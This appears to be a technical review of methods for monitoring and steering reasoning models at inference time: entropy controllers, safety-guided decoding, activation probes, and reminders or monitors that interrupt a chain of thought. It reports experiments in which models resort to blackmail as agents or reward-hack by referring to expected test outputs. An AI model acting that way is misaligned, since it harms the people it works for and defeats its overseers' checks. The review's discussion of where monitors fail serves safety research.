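For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06.

Entropy is an internal signal because it depends on all the next-token probabilities, while the text shows only the token the program drew. The same word may have been nearly certain or one of several close candidates. Entropy also depends on temperature. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.83 at a temperature of 1, 0.44 at 0.5 and 1.02 at 2, so a controller's specification has to include the temperature used to measure entropy.

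Entropy alone doesn't indicate whether a model's output is harmful. A model that has learned dangerous instructions well may write them with very low entropy, and its entropy may be higher when it chooses between two harmless openings to a poem. High entropy doesn't always reflect uncertainty about the subject either, since a model can split its probability between synonyms such as "big" and "large".

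Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so many systems estimate entropy from the most likely 20 or so. The estimate is usually close but always a little low. If the top 20 tokens hold 99% of the probability in a vocabulary of 100,000, the true entropy can be up to 0.17 nats higher.

### A feedback rule with the wrong sign

Kiruluta (2026), in *Entropic-Time Inference*, proposes a controller that keeps entropy near a target $H^*$ by updating the temperature after every token:

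$$T' = \text{clip}\left(T\,e^{\eta(H-H^*)},\ T_{\min},\ T_{\max}\right)$$

The gain $\eta$ sets the strength of the response, and "clip" keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. Kiruluta specifies a positive gain and claims that the rule moves the model towards commitment when entropy is high.

The rule does the opposite. At a temperature of 1, the three tokens above have an entropy of 0.83. This is above a target of 0.60, but with a gain of 0.5 the rule multiplies the temperature by $e^{0.5 \times 0.23}$, or 1.12. With the same logits, the entropy then rises to 0.88. A gain of −0.5 would lower the temperature to 0.89 and the entropy to 0.78.

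The general argument is short. Let $T^*$ be the temperature at which entropy equals the target. For temperatures close to it,

$$T'-T^* \approx \left(1+\eta\,T^*\frac{dH}{dT}\right)(T-T^*)$$

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, so $dH/dT$ is positive. A positive gain therefore makes the bracket greater than 1, and any deviation grows until the temperature reaches one of its limits. Kiruluta's proof of stability has a minus sign in this bracket. In an appendix, Kiruluta derives the update with the correct plus sign, but then assumes that entropy falls as temperature rises. Reversing the sign of the gain fixes the rule, provided the gain is small enough not to cause overshoot.

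The paper's results are hard to use as evidence. Kiruluta reports them relative to a baseline of 1.00 and does not name the model or the benchmarks. Temperature control alone left quality at 1.00 and reduced the variance of entropy by 15 to 20%. That reduction is surprising given the rule as printed, so the program may have used the opposite sign. Later passages describe "expected outcomes" for the same configurations. The controller is best treated as a proposal that still needs testing.

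Even a correct version would need a reason to keep entropy level throughout a long solution, because such a solution alternates between routine arithmetic and real choices.

### Step-aware temperature in compressed models

The best evidence for adjusting temperature comes from a narrower problem. Operators often store a model's numbers with only four bits each to make it faster, but the rounding errors make it less accurate. *ReSET* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that some of this loss occurs when the program draws a token. In one example, the four-bit model still ranked "three" first, but the probability of "four" had risen enough for the program to draw it occasionally, and the rest of the solution then relied on the wrong number.

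Suppose the correct digit has a probability of 95% at the usual temperature of 0.6 and a wrong digit has 5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the chance of drawing the wrong digit from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 6,900. Using a low temperature everywhere would be harmful, though, because at some points the model has to try different approaches, and a low temperature makes it too likely to repeat the few most probable ones.

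Lee and colleagues first tried a fixed rule that lowered the temperature for tokens with entropy below about 0.6 and raised it for the others. The rule failed to lower the temperature for many digits and operators in uncertain passages, where entropy rises for every kind of token. In one chain of thought, average entropy was 0.3 in one step and 0.9 in another.

ReSET therefore uses a threshold that depends on the current step. If the step's average entropy is no higher than the average for the run so far, the fixed threshold applies. Otherwise, the threshold is the step's own average. In that case, a digit with an entropy of 0.7 in a step averaging 0.9 would get the low temperature, even though 0.7 is above the fixed threshold of 0.6. The high temperature is 1.0, and the researchers chose the low temperature for each model and task using separate problems.

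The experiments used five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, with results averaged over eight runs. AIME-120 contains competition mathematics problems, GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Full precision | Four-bit | Four-bit with ReSET |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME-120 | 65.1% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
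| GPQA-Diamond | 57.3% | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.3% | 39.2% | 40.2% |

ReSET recovered half of the lost accuracy on AIME-120 and a little under half on the science questions and programming tasks. The fixed threshold reached only 60.9% accuracy on AIME-120. ReSET added about 1.5% to the time per token. Excluding the least likely tokens, a common alternative, reached at most 60.3%.

The gains were uneven. On AIME-120, Qwen3-32B improved from 74.4% to 77.5%, above its full-precision score of 75.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model lost about a point on each of the other two benchmarks. With 960 attempts per model on AIME-120, sampling noise could explain a one- or two-point difference for any single model, so the averages are more reliable. They show that temperature control can repair errors introduced by compression, which is a different problem from correcting a model that has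 drifted from its task.

Like Kiruluta's rule, ReSET raises the temperature when entropy is high, but its temperature can't keep climbing without limit because it chooses between two fixed values at each token instead of multiplying the previous temperature.

### Branching where entropy peaks

A controller can also respond to high entropy by following two continuations. *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single chain of thought and splits it when entropy passes a threshold. One copy continues with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely. Both copies reuse the text before the split. Splitting stops at a limit, usually 32 chains.

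The method relies on a link between entropy and problem difficulty. In Qwen3-4B, the average of the highest 0.1% of entropy readings in each chain had a correlation of about −0.55 with the share of correct answers to the same problem. Problems with higher peaks tended to be harder for the model, but there were many exceptions.

Scalena and colleagues compared EAGER with 32 independent attempts, using four models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. One version of EAGER takes the computation saved on easy problems and uses it for problems that reached the limit of 32. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B found at least one correct answer for 80% with either method, but EAGER cut the tokens used from 1.7 million to 0.9 million. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also stayed at 80%, while its token use fell from 2.2 million to 0.9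 million. GPT-oss 20B rose from 90% to 93%, a difference of one problem.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, the DeepSeek model's score fell from 57% to 47%. The largest advertised gain, 37%, matches the smallest model's relative improvement on AIME 2025, from 53% to 73%. That model often repeated itself in the baseline runs, and the version of EAGER that produced the gain used the correct answers to decide which problems to attempt more times. An operator normally doesn't have those answers, though developers do during training.

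A correct answer among many is also of limited use unless it can be identified. Entropy was more successful at saving computation than at improving the final answer. With majority voting, the basic version of EAGER matched the baseline of 70% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, but scored 60% instead of 67% for the DeepSeek model and 80% instead of 83% for GPT-oss.

### The shape of entropy over a chain

How entropy changes may matter more than its value at any one point. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures entropy over final answers instead of next tokens. After each step of reasoning, the model finishes the problem five times. Five identical answers give an entropy of 0, a three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61.

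Zhao calls a chain monotone if this entropy never rises from one step to the next, apart from a tiny tolerance. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, monotone chains were right much more often:

| Test | Monotone chains correct | Other chains correct | Share of chains that were monotone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 93.2% | 81.7% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500, 500 problems | 63.7% | 30.4% | 27.0% |

A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, showed a similar gap on 300 GSM8K problems (72.3% versus 37.6%). The total fall in entropy was not predictive in the 300-problem pilot with Qwen, partly because some chains converged quickly on a wrong answer.

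An operator can use this to choose which chains to run again, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the pilot, 69 of the 221 monotone chains were wrong, and 37 of the 79 others were right. The effect remained when Zhao controlled for estimated difficulty and for length, which could have explained it because longer chains have more chances to break the pattern. Still, trusting shorter chains did about as well on a measure that covers all possible cut-offs. A vote among three or five separate attempts could do slightly better when the system answered the same share of questions.

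The size of the effect is also uncertain. The gap between monotone and other chains shrank from 22 points in the GSM8K pilot to 11.5 in the full test. Qwen also answered 63% of problems correctly in the pilot but about 90% in the full test, which suggests that something other than the number of problems changed.

### Hard problems have no reliable entropy signature

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that low entropy is a sign a controller could use to tell that a model is on the right track for easier problems, but not reliably for hard ones. They sampled 1,024 chains at each of 12 temperatures from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and measured next-token entropy at a fixed temperature of 1.

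On an easy AIME problem, correct chains had clearly lower average entropy than wrong ones. On a hard problem, only 2 of 1,024 chains were correct, and their entropy was not consistently lower. Discarding high-entropy chains may therefore remove the only correct answers, though two chains are too few to establish a general pattern. Averages over a whole benchmark can hide this risk because most correct chains come from easy problems.

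Wu and colleagues also found that models solved different hard problems at different temperatures. Using all the temperatures raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by 7.3 points, averaged over the four models and five benchmarks, but took about 12 times the computation. In a fairer comparison on AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved no more problems when the researchers increased the samples at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312. When they spread the samples over many temperatures, it solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.7 points.

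Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, so a user who asks for one answer would see little benefit. But the result is evidence against any controller that uses the same entropy target for every problem. Some researchers use entropy only to decide when to insert a reminder into the chain of thought (see the next section).

### Guided decoding

Temperature can't put a less likely token ahead of a more likely one. Guided decoding can, because it gives each candidate token a score $V$ for the text that would result from choosing it. The score might be an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the finished answer will be safe. The new probability is

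$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{\beta V_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\beta V_j}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their scores are 0.1 and 0.9. With $\beta = 2$, the first gets a weight of $0.7 \times e^{0.2} = 0.85$ and the second a weight of $0.3 \times e^{1.8} = 1.81$. Dividing by the total gives new probabilities of about 0.32 and 0.68, so the second token is now the more likely one. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta = 10$ the second token's probability exceeds 99.9%.

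The exponential form is the solution to a tradeoff. As *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) explains, it follows from maximising expected reward while limiting the distance from the model's original probabilities. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The rule maximises

$$\sum_i p'_i V_i - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$$

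In the example, leaving the probabilities unchanged gives 0.34, always choosing the second token gives 0.30, and the reweighted mixture gives 0.49. A larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty for departing from the original model.

The idea is older than today's reasoning models. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) cites FUDGE (2021), which used a classifier to judge unfinished text, and Controlled Decoding (2023) and Value Augmented Sampling (2024), which used the exponential rule.

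### Computing the score from activations

Einbinder and colleagues compute $V$ with a three-layer network that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the finished answer will be safe. To score a candidate token, the system has to run the model on the text with that token added. Doing this for the whole vocabulary would be impractical, so the system scores only a small batch of candidates.

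Their own method replaces the exponential with a threshold. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and accepts the first that scores at least $c$. If none does, it takes the highest-scoring one. Tokens that meet the threshold keep their original relative probabilities, so most safe text should remain unchanged.

If $V$ were exact, there would be a limit on how often this filter altered an answer that would have been safe anyway. For prompts that all have the same chance $q$ of a safe answer, the share of safe answers affected is at most

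$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With $q = 0.9$, a threshold of $c = 0.5$ would disturb at most 11% of safe answers, and $c = 0.2$ at most 2.8%. A real score has errors, so the researchers set $c$ using a separate collection of safe answers.

They tested three models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. This table shows the share of harmless answers in their robustness test, before they added noise to the score.

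| Prompts | No steering | Exponential reweighting | Threshold filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The settings make the filter's lead hard to interpret. Reweighting used a strength of 0.2, the lowest tested. At that strength, even the largest possible difference in score changes the odds between two tokens by only 22%. The filter's settings allowed it to alter up to 45% of otherwise safe answers on HH-RLHF, 65% on BeaverTails and 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where its lead was greatest.

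Comparisons across a range of settings are more informative. At similar levels of safety, the filter kept answers closer to the original model's and was comparably or sometimes more helpful. Reweighting reduced helpfulness on answers that were already safe.

There are two reasons for caution. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the final answers, so the score may reflect the way that model judges safety. Also, when the researchers added noise twice as large as the score's normal variation, the filter still produced 94.5% harmless answers on HH-RLHF. This may mean that the filter is robust to noise, or that the improvement depended little on an accurate score.

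*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that reads activations to guide a search over several possible continuations. The system, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget. Harmful content uses up the budget, and the search heavily penalises any continuation that exhausts it. The network also takes the remaining budget as input.

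Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their method would give safe answers with a probability approaching one, but only as measured by the cost function that defines harm. They report that the working system fell short of this with Alpaca-7B, giving safe answers 91.04% of the time, but reached 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training.

Neither result establishes how these methods affect reasoning. Einbinder and colleagues measured harmlessness, helpfulness, general quality and similarity to the original answer, none of which would reliably reveal a wrong step in a proof. An operator would need to test accuracy on long problems before using either method with a reasoning model.

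### Why strong steering damages fluency

A high $\beta$ can make the score outweigh the model's own token probabilities. Suppose the natural next word has a probability of 99.9% and a score of 0.1, while an odd word has a probability of 0.1% and a score of 0.9. The odd word's probability rises to only 0.5% at $\beta = 2$, but to 75% at $\beta = 10$. The model then has to continue from a word it would almost never have chosen, and this can happen again at the next token. The score may also become less reliable on the resulting text, because its training examples came from text the model normally writes.

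Strong steering also magnifies errors in the score. Einbinder and colleagues show that if each score is wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the errors can move at most $\tanh(\beta\epsilon/2)$ of the probability to the wrong tokens. For an error of 0.1, that limit is about 10% at $\beta = 2$ and 46% at $\beta = 10$. A filter avoids this problem unless many tokens have scores near its threshold, in which case small errors can change which tokens it accepts.

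### Faults that span many steps

The effect of any one token is often too small for a token-level score to measure, even though the score predicts the outcome of the whole answer and so can, in principle, reflect distant consequences. Suppose a model gradually loses track of a condition in a problem, and its true chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.5 over 300 tokens. The average loss is 0.001 per token. At $\beta = 2$, a difference of that size changes the odds between two tokens by 0.2%, and an error of 0.05 in the score would be 50 times as large as the difference.

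This problem can get worse if the monitor reads too little of the model's internal state. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that reading only the last token at two fixed layers can discard earlier information that predicts the outcome. Such a probe may therefore miss a contradiction between the current step and one several thousand tokens back when each step looks normal on its own.

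Comparing longer passages makes the difference easier to detect. If one 300-token passage preserves the condition and another loses it, their scores should differ by 0.3, which at $\beta = 2$ changes the odds by 82%. Work on mathematical reasoning has moved toward comparing longer passages. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a scorer that can be applied at any token but uses it to choose between blocks, and *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) scores candidate chunks of reasoning.

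Reweighting also does little to correct a mistake already in the text. If the reasoning relies on a false premise, every likely next token may have a low score. For two tokens with scores of 0.10 and 0.12, a $\beta$ of 2 changes the odds by only 4%, so the model continues much as before. A threshold filter would reject every candidate and fall back on the highest-scoring one. The controller has to go back and change the earlier reasoning to remove the premise.

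## Stopping, redirecting or resampling a step of reasoning

Changing the probabilities of single tokens does little once a false premise is in the text. A controller can instead act on a whole step, meaning a sentence or paragraph of the chain of thought. The mildest option is to end the reasoning early. The controller can also keep the best of several versions of a step, or insert text to redirect the model. Developers can go further and train the model to mark the points where a monitor should decide. Only some of these methods use the model's internal state.

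| Action on the reasoning | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|
| End it once the answer looks settled | Activations |
| Generate several versions of a step and keep the best | Activations |
| Insert a safety reminder | Next-token probabilities |
| Replace or regenerate a suspect phrase | Text only |
| Insert text at random positions | Nothing |
| Run the problem again with a cue to reconsider | Next-token probabilities, if the operator reserves this for uncertain cases |
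| Stop, continue or substitute an answer at a marker | Text only |

### Stopping when the answer looks settled

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then recheck it several times. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether the answer reached so far is correct. They collected chains of thought from six open models and split them wherever the model wrote a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". A language model then found the answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong. The probes learned to predict that mark from the last layer's activation at the end of the piece.

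For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC on the MATH competition problems was 0.84. The probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues did worse on MATH, but they had to predict whether the final answer would be right, while this probe scores an answer the model has already written. Its scores were also well calibrated. Answers scored 0.9 were right about 90% of the time, so an operator can read a threshold as an expected accuracy.

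Zhang and colleagues applied a stopping rule to recorded chains from the same model. The rule took the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold and ignored everything after it. At a threshold of 0.85, it saved 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2% instead of 88.6%. At 0.9, it saved 19% with no change in accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers scored about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, which used a similar number of tokens. The test had about 500 problems, so the difference between 88.2% and 88.6% is two problems. A larger test might show a small loss at 0.85 or 0.9.

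A probe's scores can become poorly calibrated on new material even if they still rank answers well. On harder AIME problems, the probe trained on MATH still had an AUROC of 0.76, but the average gap between its scores and the true accuracy rose from 3 to 28 percentage points. An operator who set a threshold of 0.9 could no longer expect answers with that score to be correct about 90% of the time. On logic puzzles, the same probe's AUROC was only 0.63, though a probe trained on the puzzles did little better, at 0.67.

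Repeated checks also give the probe's score more chances to pass the threshold by luck, just as they create more chances for a false alarm. Operators should therefore measure calibration at the points where the system stops.

### Larger models and easy questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested early stopping on much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions need several steps of reasoning. Their probe predicts which of the four options the model will eventually choose. It needs to weigh activations from many tokens, because a linear probe on one token was right less than 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

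The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of finding the answer early. One cuts off the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. The other gives the unfinished reasoning to a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, well before the text monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA, readings of DeepSeek-R1's internal state and of its text improved at nearly the same rate.

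This is good evidence that, on easy questions, the model's text lags behind its internal state, but it is weaker evidence against text monitors. The monitor was told to reply that no answer was available unless the reasoning pointed to one, so that it wouldn't solve the question itself. Another capable model could probably predict many of the MMLU answers from the question alone. Forcing an answer needs no trained probe, so an operator should try it first if a few extra tokens at each check are acceptable.

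The table shows the savings when the system stops at 95% confidence and uses the probe's prediction as the answer. The figures come from *Reasoning Theater*, a web summary by Goodfire, which employs most of the researchers.

| Model | MMLU: tokens saved | MMLU: original accuracy kept | GPQA: tokens saved | GPQA: original accuracy kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.7% | 96.7% | 33.4% | 100.8% |
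| GPT-OSS | 61.3% | 94.9% | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The accuracy columns show the percentage of its original score that the model kept. A model that scored 90% before and kept 96.7% of its accuracy would now score 87%. The apparent gain on GPQA is about one question in a test set of 157. Lowering the threshold for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA to 80% raised the saving to 50% and kept 97% of the accuracy. Using the probe's prediction as the answer also limits the method to multiple choice, because the model would still have to write the answer to an open question.

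### What a 90% threshold loses

Suppose a model normally spends 4,000 tokens on each of 1,000 questions. A calibrated probe reaches 90% confidence on 800 of them, after 1,500 tokens on average. Stopping there saves 2 million of the 4 million tokens. Of the 800 answers, 720 are right and 80 are wrong. If the model had kept reasoning, it would have corrected 30 of the wrong answers and changed 5 of the right ones to wrong ones. Stopping early therefore gives 25 fewer correct answers, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, even though the probe was perfectly calibrated.

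More generally, let $c$ be the share of answers that are right when the system could stop, $r$ the share of wrong answers that further reasoning would correct, and $s$ the share of right answers it would spoil. Continuing changes accuracy on those questions by

$$(1-c)\,r - c\,s$$

At $c = 0.9$, further reasoning improves accuracy only if $r$ is more than nine times $s$. In the example, $r$ is 37.5% and $s$ is 0.7%, so continuing helps. An operator has to measure $r$ and $s$ by letting some runs finish, because calibration only fixes $c$. There is some evidence that $s$ is small. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found that models proposed the correct answer and later changed it in less than 3% of reasoning traces.

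Stopping a model's reasoning when a probe reaches a confidence threshold can prevent the model from correcting a mistake. In one case described by Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. It first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding option rose to 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and switched to the correct option, and the probe's prediction switched with it. A system with a 90% threshold would already have returned the wrong answer.

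These losses are probably concentrated in questions where one detail makes a familiar assumption fail, so a benchmark with few such questions would understate them. Goodfire accepts that if accuracy is all that matters, it can make sense to continue reasoning even when confidence is high. Early stopping mainly saves computation, and an operator worried about reasoning errors could instead use the same probe to give doubtful answers more time.

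### Keeping the best of several steps

A correctness probe can also choose between alternatives. In *ReProbe* (2025, published at ACL 2026), Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues trained a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters to score each step of reasoning. This is usually done with a process reward model, which scores steps from their text. The largest one they compared with the probe had about 8 billion parameters, up to 810 times as many as the probe.

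The probe is a small transformer that reads activations from every layer of the main model and averages its results over the tokens in a step. Ni and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 solutions to mathematical problems. In one version, DeepSeek-R1 labelled each step as correct or incorrect. In another, the main model labelled its own steps with access to the correct final answer.

The researchers used the scores in a beam search that keeps five unfinished solutions. At each step, the system generates five continuations of each solution, scores all 25 and keeps the best five. This removes a wrong step before the model can build on it, provided the scorer detects the mistake and one of the alternatives is better.

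The main tests used Qwen3-8B, instructed to write each step on its own line. This table compares the accuracy of a single ordinary attempt with that of beam search using the probe and the reward model that had the highest averages.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Beam search, reward model | Beam search, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 92.4% | 89.8% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 80.4% | 98.8% |
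| ProofNet, proofs | 74.1% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Trip planning | 8.1% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Calendar planning | 23.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 86.8% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| ScienceQA | 92.7% | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Average | 67.6% | 71.6% | 76.6% |

The five-point lead is impressive for a probe this small, but just over half of it comes from GSM8K, where this reward model did unusually badly and another scored 95.4%. The probe in the table is also the best of four versions, the worst of which averaged 70.0%, below the reward model. On MATH, beam search did worse than a single attempt whichever scorer it used, so selecting steps can reduce accuracy even on the kind of problem the probe was trained on.

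Choosing between complete solutions brought smaller gains. With five attempts at each planning problem and ten at each of the others, accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 59.8% for a single attempt to 62.8% when the best probe chose the solution and 61.5% when the best reward models did. At least one attempt was correct on 72.1% of problems, so the best probe achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

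The probe's advantage disappeared when a model reasoned in its usual free-form way, the case that matters more for long reasoning. With ten attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, the probe reached 60.6% and the best reward model 63.0%. A simple rule based on the probabilities the model gave its own tokens also reached 60.6%, and it needed no training.

Text and activations seem to provide partly different information. Ni and colleagues detected wrong steps in mathematics better when they combined the probe's activation-based scores with the reward models' text-based scores than when they used either alone. The probe ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the reward models. However, scoring is only part of the computation. Beam search generates about 25 continuations for each step instead of one, and a faster scorer doesn't reduce that number.

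### Inserting a safety reminder

All the candidates in a beam search may share the same fault, but inserted text can introduce a consideration the model would not have raised itself. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeRemind, which inserts a question about whether the request is safe. SafeRemind reads only the next-token probabilities.

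Kim and colleagues first sorted segments of reasoning into harmful, safe, neutral and questioning. Questions such as whether a request violates safety policies were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones, and were the segments most likely to lead directly to a refusal. Average entropy was 1.30 just before a question and about 1.47 before the other segments. The researchers interpret low entropy as a sign that the model is committing to a course, and they chose such moments for their reminders.

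SafeRemind checks the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at the end of each line. If the entropy is below 0.5, SafeRemind inserts a reminder from a prepared list, by default at most once per reasoning chain. Low entropy does not indicate harm, so harmless tasks can also trigger a reminder, and the method relies on the reminder having little effect on them.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model show that this is only partly true:

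| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reminder | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Reminder in every chain of thought | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Reminder triggered by low entropy | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The triggered reminder avoided most of the loss in mathematical performance, but the model refused nearly one in five harmless requests. The test requests were designed to sound dangerous, and included a question about what kind of drug crack is. The refusal rate should be lower in ordinary use, but would still be a serious drawback for a general assistant. Allowing up to four reminders raised safe responses to 97% and refusals of harmless requests to 24.4%.

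The measured fall of 2.2 points on MATH-500 could be due to chance. If the two runs were independent, the 95% interval would range from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 6. The size of the safety gain depends on which model judges the responses. The figures in the table come from Llama Guard 3, which classifies responses as safe or unsafe. A newer version rated 73% of the original responses safe and 92% of those with reminders, an improvement about half as large as the one in the table.

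Kim and colleagues compared their low-entropy trigger with reminders at fixed positions. A comparison with one reminder at a random line break would show more clearly whether timing the reminder by low entropy helps.

### Random insertion and resampling

Careful timing may not help. In informal experiments on open models, researchers compared three ways to edit a chain of thought, none of which used the model's internal state. The first replaced a suspect phrase with prepared text when it appeared. The second inserted the same text at random, about once in every tenth of the reasoning. The third deleted the suspect phrase and let the model try again, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appeared.

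In tests of blackmail by an agent, reward hacking and other unwanted behaviours, random insertion usually changed behaviour most. Replacing a phrase worked better only for reward hacking, perhaps because a mention of the expected test outputs is a reliable sign of cheating. Regeneration had little effect, and the model generally produced the same plan in different words.

This fits the earlier distinction between errors that vary and errors that repeat. If nearly every continuation leads to blackmail, resampling won't help much. A rule that rejects a phrase also selects only for different wording. A probe might select for a different plan, but Ni and colleagues' results on mathematics and factual questions don't establish that.

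The experiments measured whether the unwanted behaviour changed, but an operator also needs to know how the insertions affect harmless runs. Random insertion interrupts harmless runs too, and always-on reminders lowered the MATH-500 score of Kim and colleagues' model by almost nine points. A monitor may therefore still be worthwhile because it interrupts fewer harmless runs. Comparing it with random insertion at the same number of insertions per run would test this.

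### Asking the model to reconsider

Reasoning models sometimes write "wait" and change their approach without outside prompting. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such changes help. They trained small models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million attempts at mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They used GPT-4o to identify the attempts in which a model changed strategy.

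Changes of strategy were rare, and the answers that followed were usually wrong. In mathematics, the main 1.5-billion-parameter model changed strategy in 2.6% of attempts and got 14% of these right, compared with 33% of the others. Controlling for the problem reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, because a model may be more likely to change strategy when it has already gone wrong.

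The researchers then ran each problem a second time with an added sentence telling the model to reconsider and think step by step. They added this sentence after the model had finished its first attempt, not partway through its reasoning. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain on crosswords was less than half a point, and accuracy on the sliding-block puzzles stayed close to zero.

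The gain in mathematics depended on how often the model was initially wrong. The second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. This means $r$ and $s$ in the formula above are almost equal, so reconsideration helps only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 50%. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose 18 percentage points. A stronger model would probably abandon fewer correct answers, but a cue that helps a weak model may not help a strong one.

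A probe could restrict the cue to doubtful answers, but it would have to be precise. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, and a probe flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones (a 10% false positive rate). At the rates above, reconsidering the flagged answers would correct about 19 and spoil about 21, so accuracy would not improve.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found larger gains when the average entropy of the first attempt was in the highest fifth. SafeRemind acts on low entropy instead. The two findings can both be right, because a wrong answer in mathematics often comes with uncertainty, while a model may follow a harmful plan with confidence. A controller therefore needs a different entropy rule for each fault.

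Running every problem again also roughly doubles the computation. Before adopting the method, an operator should compare it with other uses of the same number of tokens, such as a vote among several attempts.

### Training the model to mark decision points

Most of the methods above have to infer where a step ends or when the model has reached an answer. Cui and colleagues avoid this by training the model to write markers in its reasoning. One marker comes before each new provisional answer, and two others signal whether the model will continue or stop. An external monitor can read these markers as text, without access to activations. The operator can also insert them to control the model.

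To create training examples, the researchers cut the model's reasoning after every step and made it answer immediately. Wherever the answer had changed, they inserted it into the reasoning with markers. Training on these examples did not reduce accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69.2% on AIME 2025 and from 53.3% to 56.7% in a text-based cooking game.

On AIME, the markers worked better for ending reasoning than for reopening it. Qwen always followed an inserted stop marker but followed a marker to continue only 31% of the time. When it did continue, it never changed its answer, while a second model, GLM-Z1-9B, changed its answer in 16% of such cases. In the cooking game, Qwen followed the marker to continue 84% of the time and the stop marker only 55%. Operators would therefore have to test each marker on the task where they plan to use it.

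To make reasoning more efficient, Cui and colleagues trained a second language model to decide at each new answer whether the first should continue. On AIME, this monitor removed up to half of the wasted tokens, meaning those written after the correct answer had appeared or in attempts that never found it. The most effective version received only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them. When the monitor was given the full reasoning, it learned to stop the first model just before that model would have stopped anyway.

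The safety test used Hazardworld, a game in which an agent collects objects on a grid and must avoid certain squares. The agent fails if it commits too many violations. The monitor checked every provisional move against rules derived from earlier games. If the agent settled on an unsafe move, the monitor replaced it with the last safe move the agent had considered, or with no move if there was none. In 80% of these cases, the agent had considered a safe move.

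| Configuration | Successful games | Average reward | Average reward, zero for failed games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 46% | 4.86 | 2.35 |
| Model with markers | 46% | 4.64 | 2.45 |
| Model with markers and monitor | 96% | 3.99 | 3.99 |

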